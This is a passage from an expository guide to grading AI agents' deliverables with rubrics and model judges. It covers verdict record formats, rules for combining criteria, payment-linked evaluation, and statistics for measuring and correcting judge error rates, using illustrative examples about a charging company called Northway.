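BankerToolBench directly measured the gap between rubric scores and acceptance. Its criteria are weighted 1, 3, 5 or 10, and bankers confirmed that failing any criterion weighted 10 would make the work unacceptable to a client. With 150 criteria and an average weight of 5, a deliverable that failed only one criterion weighted 10 would still score 740 out of 750, or 98.7%.

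Passing all the most important criteria shows only that the work has no critical failure, according to Lau and colleagues, who warn that even work scoring above 95 may not be ready for a client. This is partly because a rubric lists separate requirements, while a client also notices how they fit together. For example, a presentation can include every required chart but leave its recommendation until slide 20.

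The researchers therefore asked bankers, without using the rubric, to rate how close the work was to something they would send to their boss, from 1 (unusable) to 5 (ready to send as is). No AI deliverable received a 5. The researchers then found the rubric score that best matched ratings of 4 or 5, which meant the work needed light edits at most. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models, reached that score on 16% of tasks, and on 13% it did so in all three attempts.

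These results are from April 2026, and newer models may do better. The method is still useful because it gives the pass mark a meaning a client can understand. *DeliverBench* (2026), which has agents complete projects in several stages, reports how often an intermediate submission scores at least 90. It notes that this figure doesn't measure acceptance of the final package.

Xu and colleagues point out that one assignment may require a workbook, a report and changes to business records that all agree. A grader who checks each file separately can miss a conflict between them. If Northway's workbook gives an average charge of $19.50 and the report gives $18, the rubric needs a criterion that compares the two figures.

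### Audience and taste

Marketing copy is harder to grade because two capable readers can want different things from it. Suppose Northway asks for an email inviting delivery fleet managers to try its charging stations. Only some of the requirements can become criteria, because the rest depend on the reader.

| A grader can check | A person has to judge |
|---|---|
| Every price matches the current price list | Whether the offer appeals to a fleet manager |
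| The email has no more than 120 words and one booking link | Whether the opening makes the reader continue |
| It includes the required legal notice | Whether it sounds like Northway |
| It makes no promise that the company hasn't approved | Whether a joke is funny or irritating |

A style guide can move some items into the left-hand column. For example, "sound friendly" might become "address the reader as 'you' and avoid technical terms". But an email can follow both rules and still be dull. More rules may also make every email sound the same, so it's better to leave some questions open and name the person who will answer them.

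Experts disagree even about work that seems less subjective than advertising. When bankers reviewed the same deliverables without a rubric, they found very different flaws. Committees had trouble agreeing on criteria, and the rubrics they wrote for similar tasks varied haphazardly. Lau and colleagues then gave them templates, target weights for each category and draft criteria written by a model.

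With finished rubrics, bankers agreed on 84.6% of individual criteria in that study and on 92.1% in the later one. These figures aren't directly comparable with GDPval's 70.8% agreement on which deliverable was better, but narrow questions probably do leave less room for taste. Bankers can still disagree with what the rubric settled in advance, since one who thinks it ignores the main problem with a presentation can agree with every verdict on its criteria.

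Other studies found limited agreement on overall quality. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, experts agreed on which research report they preferred only 55% of the time. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human code that their own projects had accepted. One expert's opinion of a piece of marketing copy is therefore weak evidence of what other readers will think.

Judges should be chosen according to the purpose of the work. Fleet managers can say whether Northway's email would persuade them, while the company's marketing director can say whether it fits the brand. A professional copywriter may notice weaknesses that the others would miss, but isn't the intended reader. Showing each judge two versions in random order, without saying who wrote them, reduces the influence of their views about AI. Judges should also be able to reject both versions.

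If many people will receive the email, Northway can send each version to a random group and count the bookings. This is a better measure of the effect on customers than an expert's prediction. The factual criteria are still needed, because an exaggerated promise may well attract more bookings than an honest one.

A model can help shorten a list of drafts, but the agreement rates for the two automated graders suggest that it will often choose differently from an expert. Those rates cover many professions, and agreement on advertising alone could be lower. When people disagree about the final drafts, their individual choices and reasons are more useful to the marketing director than an average score. If two fleet managers reject the email because it hides the price, the writer can fix that. If readers disagree about the joke, the director has to decide which of them matter more.

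## Writing the verdict

A grader who finds a typed number where Northway's workbook needs a formula should record more than the word "fail". The agent needs to know which cell to change, and the finance team may want to confirm the fault before sending the work back. Someone may also question the verdict months later, when the file, the rubric and the grader's model have all changed.

### A complete record

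Suppose Northway asks an agent for a workbook of its electricity bills and a one-page memo about its average demand charge. An agent judge might return this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deliverable | charges.xlsx (fingerprint 7c1e) and memo.docx (fingerprint 03ab), second draft |
| Brief and rubric | Brief of 1 October 2026; rubric version 3 |
| Grader | Agent judge, model release of August 2026, instructions version 5; can open files and fetch web pages |
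| Date of grading | 5 October 2026 |
| Overall result | Revise. Criterion 1 is required and not met. Criterion 3 is required and needs a person to check it. |
| Comment on the rubric | No criterion checks that the workbook covers all 120 stations. |

| Criterion | Decision | Evidence | Reason | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Summary sheet calculates the average from the bills. (Required) | Not met | Summary sheet, cell B4: 19.5 entered as a value | Raising the urban rate from $24 to $30 left the average at $19.50 | None |
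| 2. The memo and the workbook give the same average. (Required) | Met | Memo, paragraph 2: "$19.50 per kilowatt"; Summary sheet, cell B4 | The figures match | None |
| 3. The urban rate matches the utility's current price list. (Required) | Could not be assessed | The price list asked for a login at 14:10 on 5 October | The judge had nothing to compare the rate with | The rate may be right; someone with a login can check |
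| 4. The memo recommends a way to lower the charges. | Met | Memo, last paragraph | It proposes limiting the number of cars that charge at once | Another grader might expect an estimate of the saving |

The record includes the full text of each criterion because "criterion 1" could mean something else in the next version of the rubric. The evidence column shows where to look, and the reason explains why that evidence leads to the decision. The judge describes its doubts in words because a figure such as "80% confident" means little until someone has checked how often the judge is right when it gives that figure.

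A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing the file changes the code, so the finance team can confirm that it has the draft the judge graded.

The grader's version is easy to overlook. Promptfoo, a tool for testing language-model applications, chooses its default judge based on which AI company's access key it finds (Promptfoo, *LLM Rubric*), so two developers could run the same test and get verdicts from different models without noticing.

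### Three formats in use

Promptfoo prompts its judge to return a reason, a score from 0 to 1 and a pass field that is true or false. The pass field decides the result unless the developer also sets a minimum score. Without a minimum, an answer that scores 0 still passes if the judge sets the pass field to true. If the judge omits that field, any score above 0 counts as a pass, however low. A developer who stores both a score and a decision should state which one determines the result.

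The format has no separate field for evidence, so the judge has to put any evidence in its reason. Promptfoo's *Agent Rubric* describes a judge that can inspect files. This judge returns the same three fields, but Promptfoo also keeps details such as the judge's tool calls, so a reviewer can see which files it opened.

The grader in LangChain's *Grading rubrics* records the name of each criterion and whether the work passed it. For a failed criterion, it adds a "gap" describing what the agent should fix. LangChain's software requires a gap for every failed criterion and rejects one for a passed criterion. Passed criteria therefore have no explanation of their own, and someone looking for false passes has only a general explanation of the whole verdict.

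Anthropic's skill-creator, a tool for writing and testing reusable agent instructions called skills, keeps more evidence. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes how its tests can show whether a skill still works with a new model. According to Anthropic's *JSON Schemas*, the grading file lists each criterion, whether it passed, and the evidence for that decision, for passes as well as failures. One example reads: "No spreadsheet was created. The output was a text file."

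The file also lists claims that the grader extracted from the work, each with its own evidence. The grader's instructions, *Grader Agent*, divide these into factual, process and quality claims. In its example, the claim that the agent had filled in every required field is false because one section is blank. The pass rate counts only the criteria, so this false claim doesn't lower it, and someone has to read the list to notice the problem.

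The file also has a section for criticizing the criteria. *Grader Agent* gives the example of a criterion that requires a document to include the name John Smith. The work passes, but the grader notes that an invented document containing the name would pass too. The grader also reports incorrect phone numbers that no criterion covered.

### Why pass and fail are too few

Some gradings end without a sound pass or fail. LangChain's grader has five possible outcomes for a whole piece of work:

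| Outcome | What happened | Does the agent try again? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The work passed every criterion | No |
| Needs revision | The work failed at least one criterion | Yes |
| Iteration limit reached | The grader still wants changes, but the agent has used all its attempts | No |
| Failed | The rubric is faulty, or the grader cannot apply it | No |
| Grader error | The grader itself broke down, for example because the model took too long to respond | No |

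"Failed" is a confusing name because it describes a fault in the rubric, and the work itself may be excellent. Anthropic's Outcomes feature uses the word in much the same way, for instance when the rubric contradicts the task description. The feature also has an "interrupted" outcome for sessions that someone stops.

For individual criteria, however, LangChain's grader can still choose only pass or fail. Neither verdict fits the price list that the judge couldn't open. *Grader Agent* tells the grader to fail any criterion it cannot verify, on the principle that the work has to earn a pass. This prevents some false passes, but it can also make the agent revise its work needlessly. With a "could not be assessed" verdict, the question would go to someone who can open the page.

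Google Cloud's *RubricVerdict*, a format for the result on one criterion, makes the true-or-false decision optional. Leaving it blank is better than guessing, but readers can't tell from a blank whether the grader lacked evidence or never ran. The record should include what the grader tried and who could settle the question.

Grader errors can also turn into passes. Suppose an email must not apologise, and the software checks this criterion by asking whether the email apologises and reversing the answer. If a crash counted as "no", reversing it would produce a pass. Promptfoo avoids this by reporting a grader error as a failure whether or not the answer is meant to be reversed. This prevents false passes, but anyone counting bad emails should leave out the failures caused by grader errors.

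### Who or what is at fault

A criterion can be unmet because the agent did poor work, because the criterion is wrong or because the task is impossible. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorkGenesis*, separate these causes while building practice tasks for training agents. Each task consists of a request, a set of files and a rubric. The system tests it as follows:

1. An agent attempts the task without seeing the rubric.
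2. A model judge scores the result on each criterion.
3. The system attributes every criterion that received less than full marks to the agent, the rubric or the task, or to more than one of them.
4. It repairs the faults in the rubric and the task, leaves the agent's failures alone, and tests the revised task.

The system accepts a task once it finds no more rubric or task faults. If it still finds a rubric or task fault for the same criterion after three rounds, it discards the task and builds another. Repairs can change the request, the rubric and any invented files, but not the real documents the task is based on.

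The same causes apply to Northway's workbook, and each one gives a different person something to do:

| Cause | Example | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent typed in the average instead of calculating it | The agent revises the workbook |
| Rubric | A criterion requires a chart that the brief never asked for | The rubric's owner corrects it, and the grader regrades the work |
| Task | The brief asks for the average in 2025, but the folder contains only bills from 2024 | Northway supplies the missing bills or changes the brief |

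Zhu and colleagues built tasks with an average of 42.1 criteria each. In the first versions, the system attributed 1.66 criteria per task to faults in the rubric and 0.92 to faults in the task, together up to about 6% of the criteria. Both figures fell to zero after three rounds. This was inevitable for the tasks they kept, because the system repairs each task until it finds no such faults, or else discards it.

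The zero is therefore weak evidence that the tasks are sound. The same model, GLM-5.2, built, attempted and graded the tasks and decided what was at fault, so it could have missed its own misunderstandings. Zhu and colleagues mention manual inspection but don't report how often the attributions were right. The system also checks only criteria on which the agent lost marks, so it would miss a criterion that lets bad work pass.

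The scheme has no label for a mistake by the judge. If the judge overlooks a formula and marks criterion 1 as not met, the system has to attribute the failure to the agent, the rubric or the task. A grader of real work needs a fourth label, "grader", for such mistakes, and the remedy for them is to grade the criterion again.

### Rules for the overall result

Most graders combine their decisions on individual criteria by one of three rules:

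- All must pass. The work passes only if it meets every criterion, as LangChain requires.
- Weighted sum with a threshold. The work passes if its weighted score reaches a pass mark.
- Required items plus a score. The work must meet every required criterion and also reach a pass mark.

Microsoft's *rubric evaluators* let the developer set each criterion's weight and a pass mark between 0 and 1. IBM grades each criterion pass or fail and reports the average, so all criteria count equally. Promptfoo can group checks and pass the group if enough of them pass.

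Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria of equal weight and a grader that is right 95% of the time on each, with independent errors. Under "all must pass", flawless work passes only if the grader makes no mistake:

0.95²⁰ = 0.36.

Work with one real defect passes only if the grader misses the defect and gets the other 19 criteria right:

0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.02.

This rule lets through very little bad work, but it rejects flawless work 64% of the time. With a pass mark of 18 out of 20, flawless work passes 92% of the time, because the grader can make two mistakes without changing the result. But work with one defect passes 76% of the time, even if the defect is an instruction that could electrocute a technician, because work that fails one criterion can still score 19.

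The third rule in this table has the same pass mark but makes three of the 20 criteria required:

| Rule | Flawless work passes | Work with one defect in a required item passes | Work with one defect elsewhere passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 must pass | 36% | 2% | 2% |
| At least 18 must pass | 92% | 76% | 76% |
| At least 18 must pass, including the 3 required items | 81% | 4% | 70% |

The combined rule is usually the best choice for accepting work, because it is strict about serious faults but tolerates a few small ones. It depends on choosing the required criteria well. If the client makes all 20 criteria required, the combined rule becomes the same as "all must pass".

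Longer rubrics make the first rule much harsher. With 150 criteria, as in BankerToolBench, a grader that is right 95% of the time on each criterion would pass flawless work about once in 2,200 attempts. Even with only 20 criteria, the grader would have to be right about 99.5% of the time on each to pass flawless work 90% of the time.

A judge's errors are rarely independent. A judge that can't open one sheet may get every criterion about that sheet wrong and all the others right. At the same average accuracy, more gradings have no mistakes when errors cluster, so flawless work would pass an "all must pass" rule more than 36% of the time.

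A second check of each "not met" decision can also help. Suppose a criterion fails only if both checks find it unmet, and their errors are independent. Under "all must pass", flawless work then passes 95% of the time, but work with one defect passes 9% of the time instead of 2%. Rerunning the same judge may help much less because it can repeat its mistake, so a person or a different kind of check is a better choice.

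The scoring rule also affects how good an agent looks. Zhu and colleagues tested six large models on two sets of professional tasks. On GDPval tasks, the models' average rubric scores ranged from 86.5 to 91.6 out of 100. On APEX-Agents, where an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, pass rates ranged from 15.2% to 38.9%. The tasks also differ, so the rule explains only part of this gap.

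#### Scores with missing decisions

The result can depend on how the grader counts criteria they could not assess. Suppose the work meets 16 of 20 equally weighted criteria, fails two, and the grader cannot assess the other two. The score is 80% if the unassessed criteria count as unmet, 90% if they count as met, and 89% (16 of 18) if they are left out. With a pass mark of 75%, the work passes in all three cases. With a pass mark of 85%, the result depends on the two unassessed criteria, so someone should settle them before the grader announces the result.

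Some criteria don't apply to every deliverable, so Microsoft's judge can check whether a criterion is relevant before scoring it. Developers can skip this check by marking a criterion as always applicable, which makes sense for every required item. Otherwise, the judge could mistakenly decide that a safety warning is irrelevant and remove the most important criterion from the score.

### After the verdict

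If the agent can fix an unmet criterion, it usually revises its work next. LangChain explains that when its grader runs out of attempts or breaks down, the software leaves the agent's last answer unchanged and records the outcome separately. An application that displays the answer without checking the outcome would deliver unapproved work as if it had passed.

The agent, or whoever is responsible for it, should also be able to appeal the verdict. Suppose the judge marked criterion 1 as not met because it read an old copy of the workbook. An appeal could name the right file and the cell containing the formula, and a different grader could check that cell without repeating the whole assessment.

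An appeal may also show that the criterion itself is wrong. Once the rubric's owner corrects it, a command in the testing tool agent-exam can regrade saved attempts without running the agent again. The earlier verdict should stay on file, since replacing it would hide the mistake from anyone studying the grader's accuracy.

Human reviewers have limited time, so they should start with required criteria that the grader could not assess and with scores so close to the pass mark that changing one decision could change the verdict. They should also read some confident passes, because people seldom appeal a false pass.

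Acceptance is the client's decision and can differ from the verdict. If Northway needs the average for a meeting that afternoon, the finance team may use the workbook even though it has a typed number instead of a formula. The record should still list criterion 1 as not met and add who accepted the work, when and why. Marking the criterion as "met" would suggest that the formula existed.

### When a verdict releases money

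Some proposals for paying agents connect the verdict directly to the payment. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard for Ethereum, a shared digital ledger on which programs can hold and transfer money. It is still a draft. A job works as follows:

1. The client creates the job, names an evaluator and locks the payment in a program.
2. The provider, which can be an agent, submits a reference to the finished work, such as its fingerprint.
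3. The evaluator marks the job as complete, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client.
4. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

Once the provider has submitted the work, only the evaluator can complete or reject the job. The evaluator can be a person's account, another program or the client, who could then reject the work, keep it and get the money back. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes, and they recommend a reputation system or a financial stake for valuable jobs. The standard has no process for disputes, so a rejection is final.

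*ERC-8183* lets the evaluator attach a reason, such as the fingerprint of a file containing its evidence, but doesn't require a reason, a rubric or separate decisions on the rubric's criteria. A contributor to its forum discussion objects that two evaluators' verdicts on the same type of job aren't comparable without a standard format.

The standard's sample program also creates a conflict of interest. It lets the operator set a fee for the evaluator but pays it only when the evaluator marks the job as complete, so an evaluator that rejects bad work gets nothing. Elsewhere in the *ERC-8183* discussion, the developer of a related system proposes charging whether the evaluator completes or rejects the job, and an evaluator named AHM agrees that paying only for completion would undermine independent verdicts.

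The discussion includes the record of a job on a test network. AHM gave it a score of 58 and a grade of D, marked its confidence as "INSUFFICIENT" and completed the job. According to the record, confidence was low because there was no transaction history, and this was not a sign of bad behaviour. The record doesn't cover the quality of the work. AHM argued that acting on a verdict with so little evidence would be wrong, but it did act by completing the job, which released the payment.

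Another participant asked whether evaluators should be able to abstain. AHM's representative opposed this, arguing that the client would get less information, evaluators would have less reason to improve, and the next evaluator might abstain too. The objection about information is weak, because an abstention could include the same score and explanation. Publishing how often each evaluator abstains would partly address the concern about incentives. The risk of repeated abstentions is more serious, because someone eventually has to decide who gets the money.

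ThoughtProof, the company that had submitted the work, reviewed and approved AHM's decision. Under the skill-creator's instructions, the same lack of evidence would have led to a fail.

AHM plans to keep the payment locked when its confidence is too low, so that a person or another evaluator has time to review the work. Under the draft standard, that review has to finish before the deadline. After the deadline, anyone can trigger the refund, so a slow review could leave the provider unpaid for good work.

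## Measuring how often a grader is wrong

A client who pays on a grader's verdict should know how often the grader passes bad work and fails good work. To find out, someone has to compare its verdicts with careful human ones on the same deliverables:

1. Draw a random sample of the kind of work the grader will handle.
2. Have two people label each criterion as met or not met. They work separately and don't see the grader's verdicts, which could influence them.
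3. Settle each disagreement by going back to the file and the wording of the criterion.
4. Run the grader on the same files, with its normal instructions, and compare its verdicts with the settled labels.

If the two people often disagree about a criterion, its wording is probably unclear, and the rubric's owner should fix it before anyone blames the grader. Sampling many deliverables also helps, because a grader's mistakes tend to cluster within a file. For example, 200 criteria from 40 workbooks are more informative than 200 criteria from two workbooks.

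### Balanced accuracy and kappa

Suppose Northway tests its grader on 200 criteria and counts the results:

| Settled human label | Grader says met | Grader says not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Not met | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

The grader is right on 182 of the 200 criteria, or 91%. But a grader that marked everything as met would be right on 80%. *Balanced accuracy* allows for this by giving the met and unmet criteria equal weight:

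balanced accuracy = (share of met criteria that the grader passes + share of unmet criteria that it fails) ÷ 2.

Northway's grader passes 95% of the met criteria and fails 75% of the unmet ones, so its balanced accuracy is 85%. A grader that marked every criterion as met would score 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

*Cohen's kappa* compares the agreement between two graders with the agreement they would reach by chance:

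kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

In the table, the people marked 80% of the criteria as met and the grader marked 81%. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.80 × 0.81 + 0.20 × 0.19 = 68.6% of the criteria. They actually agreed on 91%, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.686) ÷ (1 − 0.686) = 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

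Kappa suits a comparison between two people because it treats both sides alike, while balanced accuracy suits a comparison between a grader and the settled labels because it assumes the labels are right. Either number can hide the rate of false passes, which is what a client most needs to know. A grader that passes 75% of met criteria and fails 95% of unmet ones also has a balanced accuracy of 85%, but it gives only a fifth as many false passes as Northway's.

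The false-pass rate is also harder to measure, because there is usually less bad work to test on. Northway's grader passed 10 of 40 unmet criteria. With a sample of only 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%. Adding more bad work would narrow that range. Northway could create some by planting defects in good files, though planted defects may be easier to spot than natural ones.

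### RuVerBench

Peng, Qi and colleagues, in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built RuVerBench (June 2026) in much the same way. It contains 2,458 judgments, each on whether one fixed output meets one criterion. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports and 843 transcripts of coding agents. The reports average about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the transcripts 49,400. The criteria come from existing benchmarks, including ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II.

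Hired annotators and a group from the research team each labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.808, and the research team then resolved the disagreements. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per judgment. Agreement is often lower on broader questions, such as which of two GDPval deliverables is better or whether a project should merge a code change. These questions may have no settled answer to test a grader against.

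Eighteen models then judged the same items from the text alone. Each score below is a model's balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Research team's annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
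| Average of the two human groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

On research reports, the best judge was about as accurate as the people. On coding transcripts, the best judge came within about a point of the human average but was more than five points behind the hired annotators. The comparison favours the people because any label that both groups of people agreed on became the right answer, so a judge that disagreed was marked wrong even if both groups were wrong.

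The best judge for one kind of work may not be the best for another. GPT-5.4 came first on coding transcripts but fifth on research reports, where it was weakest on criteria about reasoning. Small differences in score mean little, especially on coding, where only 145 of the 843 criteria were unmet, an average of 36 per category. Changing one verdict on an unmet criterion therefore moves a category's score by more than a point. The team tested the commercial models in April and May 2026, and newer ones may do better.

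#### What the judges got wrong

Peng and colleagues read the verdicts that judges got wrong and found two main errors. The judges either accepted partial fulfilment of a criterion or added requirements that it didn't contain.

In one case of partial fulfilment, a criterion required a table row to give a study's title, its statistical test and a point about diversification across industries. The judge passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. In a case of the second kind, a report described a filter that blocks copied code. The judge failed it because the report did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

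A judge can also grade by its own standard instead of the criterion. One criterion required an agent to answer in Chinese, but the judge passed an English answer because the user had written in English.

The same model can grade one kind of work strictly and another leniently. GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as requirements when it graded coding transcripts, yet it accepted near matches in research reports. A client therefore can't assume that a grader known to be strict will be strict on the client's deliverables.

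#### Why everyday grading may be less accurate

Peng and colleagues' test left out criteria that were ambiguous, depended on personal taste, needed missing information or combined several conditions. It might therefore have left out item 5 in Anthropic's charging rubric, on which the grader gave a false pass.

The ambiguous and unverifiable criteria made up only about 6% of the total. If a judge that scored 94.7 on the rest did no better than chance on these, its overall score would fall to about 92. But the criteria came from benchmarks whose builders had already checked them, and a rubric someone writes in ten minutes is likely to have more faults.

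The judges also had an easier job than many graders do. For research reports, they had to decide whether the report covered the content of a criterion, without access to sources. A judge could mark "gives the operator's net loss" as met without knowing whether the figure was right. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well these models would detect false claims.

### RAND's tests against expert scores

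*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, looked at scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Models graded school essays, answers to biology questions, responses to harmful requests and records of agents trying to order DNA, all of which experts had already scored. The researchers measured the average gap between a model's score and the experts' score as a share of the scoring scale.

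With the simplest method, which gave the model the whole rubric in one call, GPT-4.1 was off by 13% of the scale on essays, 12% on biology, 10% on harmful requests and 4% on DNA orders. Three people without expertise also graded essays, and another three graded biology answers. After adjustment for differences between graders, GPT-4.1's error was three percentage points lower than theirs on essays, with no clear difference on biology. Grading 47 essays cost $0.19 and took ten seconds, compared with $300 and five hours for one person.

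More elaborate methods often did worse. When a model rewrote the rubric for harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 10% to 44%. Splitting that rubric into smaller criteria raised the error to 24%, though splitting made almost no difference on essays.

This result is a reason to be wary of letting a model rewrite a rubric, and it agrees with what Sharma and colleagues found when a model expanded their criteria. It does not contradict the advice to break a brief into yes-or-no criteria. The experts had given each response an overall grade, and the split version had to reproduce that grade from parts that a model had written and weighted using artificial examples. A client who wants to know whether cell B4 contains a formula has no overall grade to reproduce.

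Dev and colleagues used models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and suggest testing reasoning models next. Their measure, average error, doesn't give the rate of false passes. A grader with an average error of 12% could be slightly wrong about every deliverable or badly wrong about a few, and the second would usually be worse for a client.

### Prompts, batches and repeated votes

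Peng and colleagues also tested common ways to make a judge more accurate or cheaper, using six models on a fifth of their data. If this subset has the same mix as the full set, it contains only about 29 unmet coding criteria. Changing the verdict on just one of them could move a model's overall coding score by nearly two points, so only the larger effects are reliable.

#### Strict and flexible instructions

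A strict prompt told judges to pass a requirement only if it was explicitly and completely fulfilled. On coding transcripts, this prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A flexible prompt, which accepted equivalent wording, lowered five of the six coding scores. On research reports, neither prompt changed any score by more than four points.

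The two weakest of the six models gained the most from the strict prompt, and Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. But Kimi K2.6, the strongest, lost nine points. It's safer to test a new prompt on labelled examples than to assume that "be strict" will help.

#### Several criteria in one call

Batching means asking for several verdicts in one call, which saves money because the judge reads the deliverable only once. On research reports, batches of two to four criteria changed scores by −6.5 to +2.3 points compared with one criterion per call. On coding transcripts, every model was less accurate with four or five criteria per call, mostly by 15 to 35 points.

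The agent judge that Dücker and colleagues tested handled about 16 criteria per session well, perhaps because it could reopen the relevant file for each one. The judges in RuVerBench, by contrast, had to find everything in one long transcript.

RAND found that, on biology answers, asking about one item at a time reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26% to 16%. It raised GPT-4.1's error from 12% to 14%, but that increase could be due to chance.

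A strong judge can probably grade a short report on several criteria at once. For long transcripts, grading one criterion per call is safer until a test on labelled work shows that batching criteria does no harm.

#### Asking the same judge again

A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so some developers run a judge several times and take the majority verdict. For the six models, this raised coding scores by up to 4.5 points and research scores by no more than 1.2. Most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

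Voting helps only when the judge is right more often than not on that particular criterion. If it gives the right answer with probability *p* on each run, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.7, this is 78%, so voting helps. With *p* = 0.3, it is 22%, so voting makes the verdict worse.

When GPT-OSS-120B graded coding transcripts, it was usually right on about 80% of the criteria, and extra votes made it more reliable on those. It was usually wrong on the other 20%, where extra votes removed its occasional correct answers. Its overall score rose by 0.6 points with three votes and fell by 3.6 with nine.

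### Panels of different models

Voting might work better with different models, because they may not make the same mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared on average only 16.1% of their errors on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that most errors come from each judge's tendencies rather than the difficulty of the criteria.

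Two judges' errors can have a low overlap and still be correlated. Overlap here is the number of criteria both judges get wrong divided by the number at least one gets wrong. If each judge is wrong on 10 of 100 criteria, an overlap of 16% means they share about three errors, whereas independent judges would share one on average.

Statisticians can convert shared errors into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they are worth

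*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. In the example, *r* is about 0.2, so three judges are worth slightly more than two. Their majority verdict would be wrong on between 3 and 8 of the 100 criteria, depending on how often all three err together. Either is better than 10, but Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes by one model, so this is an estimate.

Direct tests of panels have given less encouraging results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each question. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

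The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of one set of questions, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine agreed on a question in the first set, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

These questions were much shorter than an agent's deliverable. People also disagree on many of them, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. The RuVerBench overlap suggests that the correlation could be lower with a precise rubric.

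*SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, found a similar correlation, but its panel did better than every individual judge. The panel's 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Error correlation averaged 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But a new family doesn't guarantee much independence. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's test was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also finds that changing the model family, prompt or training seed doesn't eliminate shared errors, and estimates that its ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

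For a client with labelled examples, the simplest choice is to find the best single judge and check whether a panel beats it. Without labels, nobody can tell which judge is best, so a panel of judges from two or three model families is a reasonable precaution. Split votes are also good candidates for human review, because in Kohli's first test the majority was right 90.9% of the time when the judges were unanimous and 63.1% when they weren't.

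### Order, length and family

Model judges can favour an answer because of its position, its length or the model that wrote it. Recent evidence is clearest for position. Kohli asked the nine judges to choose the better of two responses, with a prompt designed to prevent bias, and all nine still showed some preference for the first. Randomising the order evens out this bias over many comparisons, but it can still produce the wrong winner in any one of them. For a single decision, the grader should compare the deliverables in both orders and call it a tie if the winner changes.

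The evidence on length is harder to interpret. Dev and colleagues mention length bias as a known problem but don't measure it separately. Sharma and colleagues found a link between length and score, but it may not be a bias. A direct test is to add a few accurate but irrelevant paragraphs to a deliverable and grade it again. No verdict should change unless its criterion concerns length or relevance.

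A grader's bias towards models from its own family is just as hard to isolate. The weaker results of GDPval's automated grader on OpenAI's own models could have other causes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge underrated a model from its own family. Google's Gemma 4 judged answers to biology questions from an older Gemma model and a Qwen model. The Gemma answers were 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge put them 11.5 points behind. Mistral Large, which is related to neither model, put them 12.7 points behind. Family bias can't explain either of these serious errors.

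One comparison of two small models doesn't show that favouritism is rare. A client can check for it by calculating false-pass and false-fail rates separately for each model whose work it grades. These rates can also differ for reasons unrelated to model family, and any difference matters for the next step.

### Correcting a pass rate

Once the error rates are known, simple arithmetic can estimate how much of the work is really good. Suppose a grader passes 95% of good deliverables and 25% of bad ones, and 60% of all deliverables pass. If *g* is the share that is really good, the passes consist of 95% of *g* and 25% of the rest:

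0.60 = 0.95*g* + 0.25(1 − *g*).

Solving for *g* gives

*g* = (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ (0.95 − 0.25) = 50%.

The grader passes 60% of the work, but only half of all the work is good. Out of 1,000 deliverables, it passes 475 of the 500 good ones and 125 of the 500 bad ones. So 475 of its 600 passes, or 79%, are correct.

The share of passes that are deserved depends heavily on the quality of the work. If only 100 of the 1,000 deliverables are good, the grader passes 95 of them, along with 225 of the 900 bad ones. Only 95 of the 320 passes, or about 30%, are then deserved, although the grader's error rates on good and bad work haven't changed. A client who switches to a cheaper and worse agent should therefore trust each pass less.

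*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for model judges. It comes from medical statistics, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction also shows that, with these error rates, an uncorrected pass rate is too high when less than 83% of the work is good and too low when more than 83% is good.

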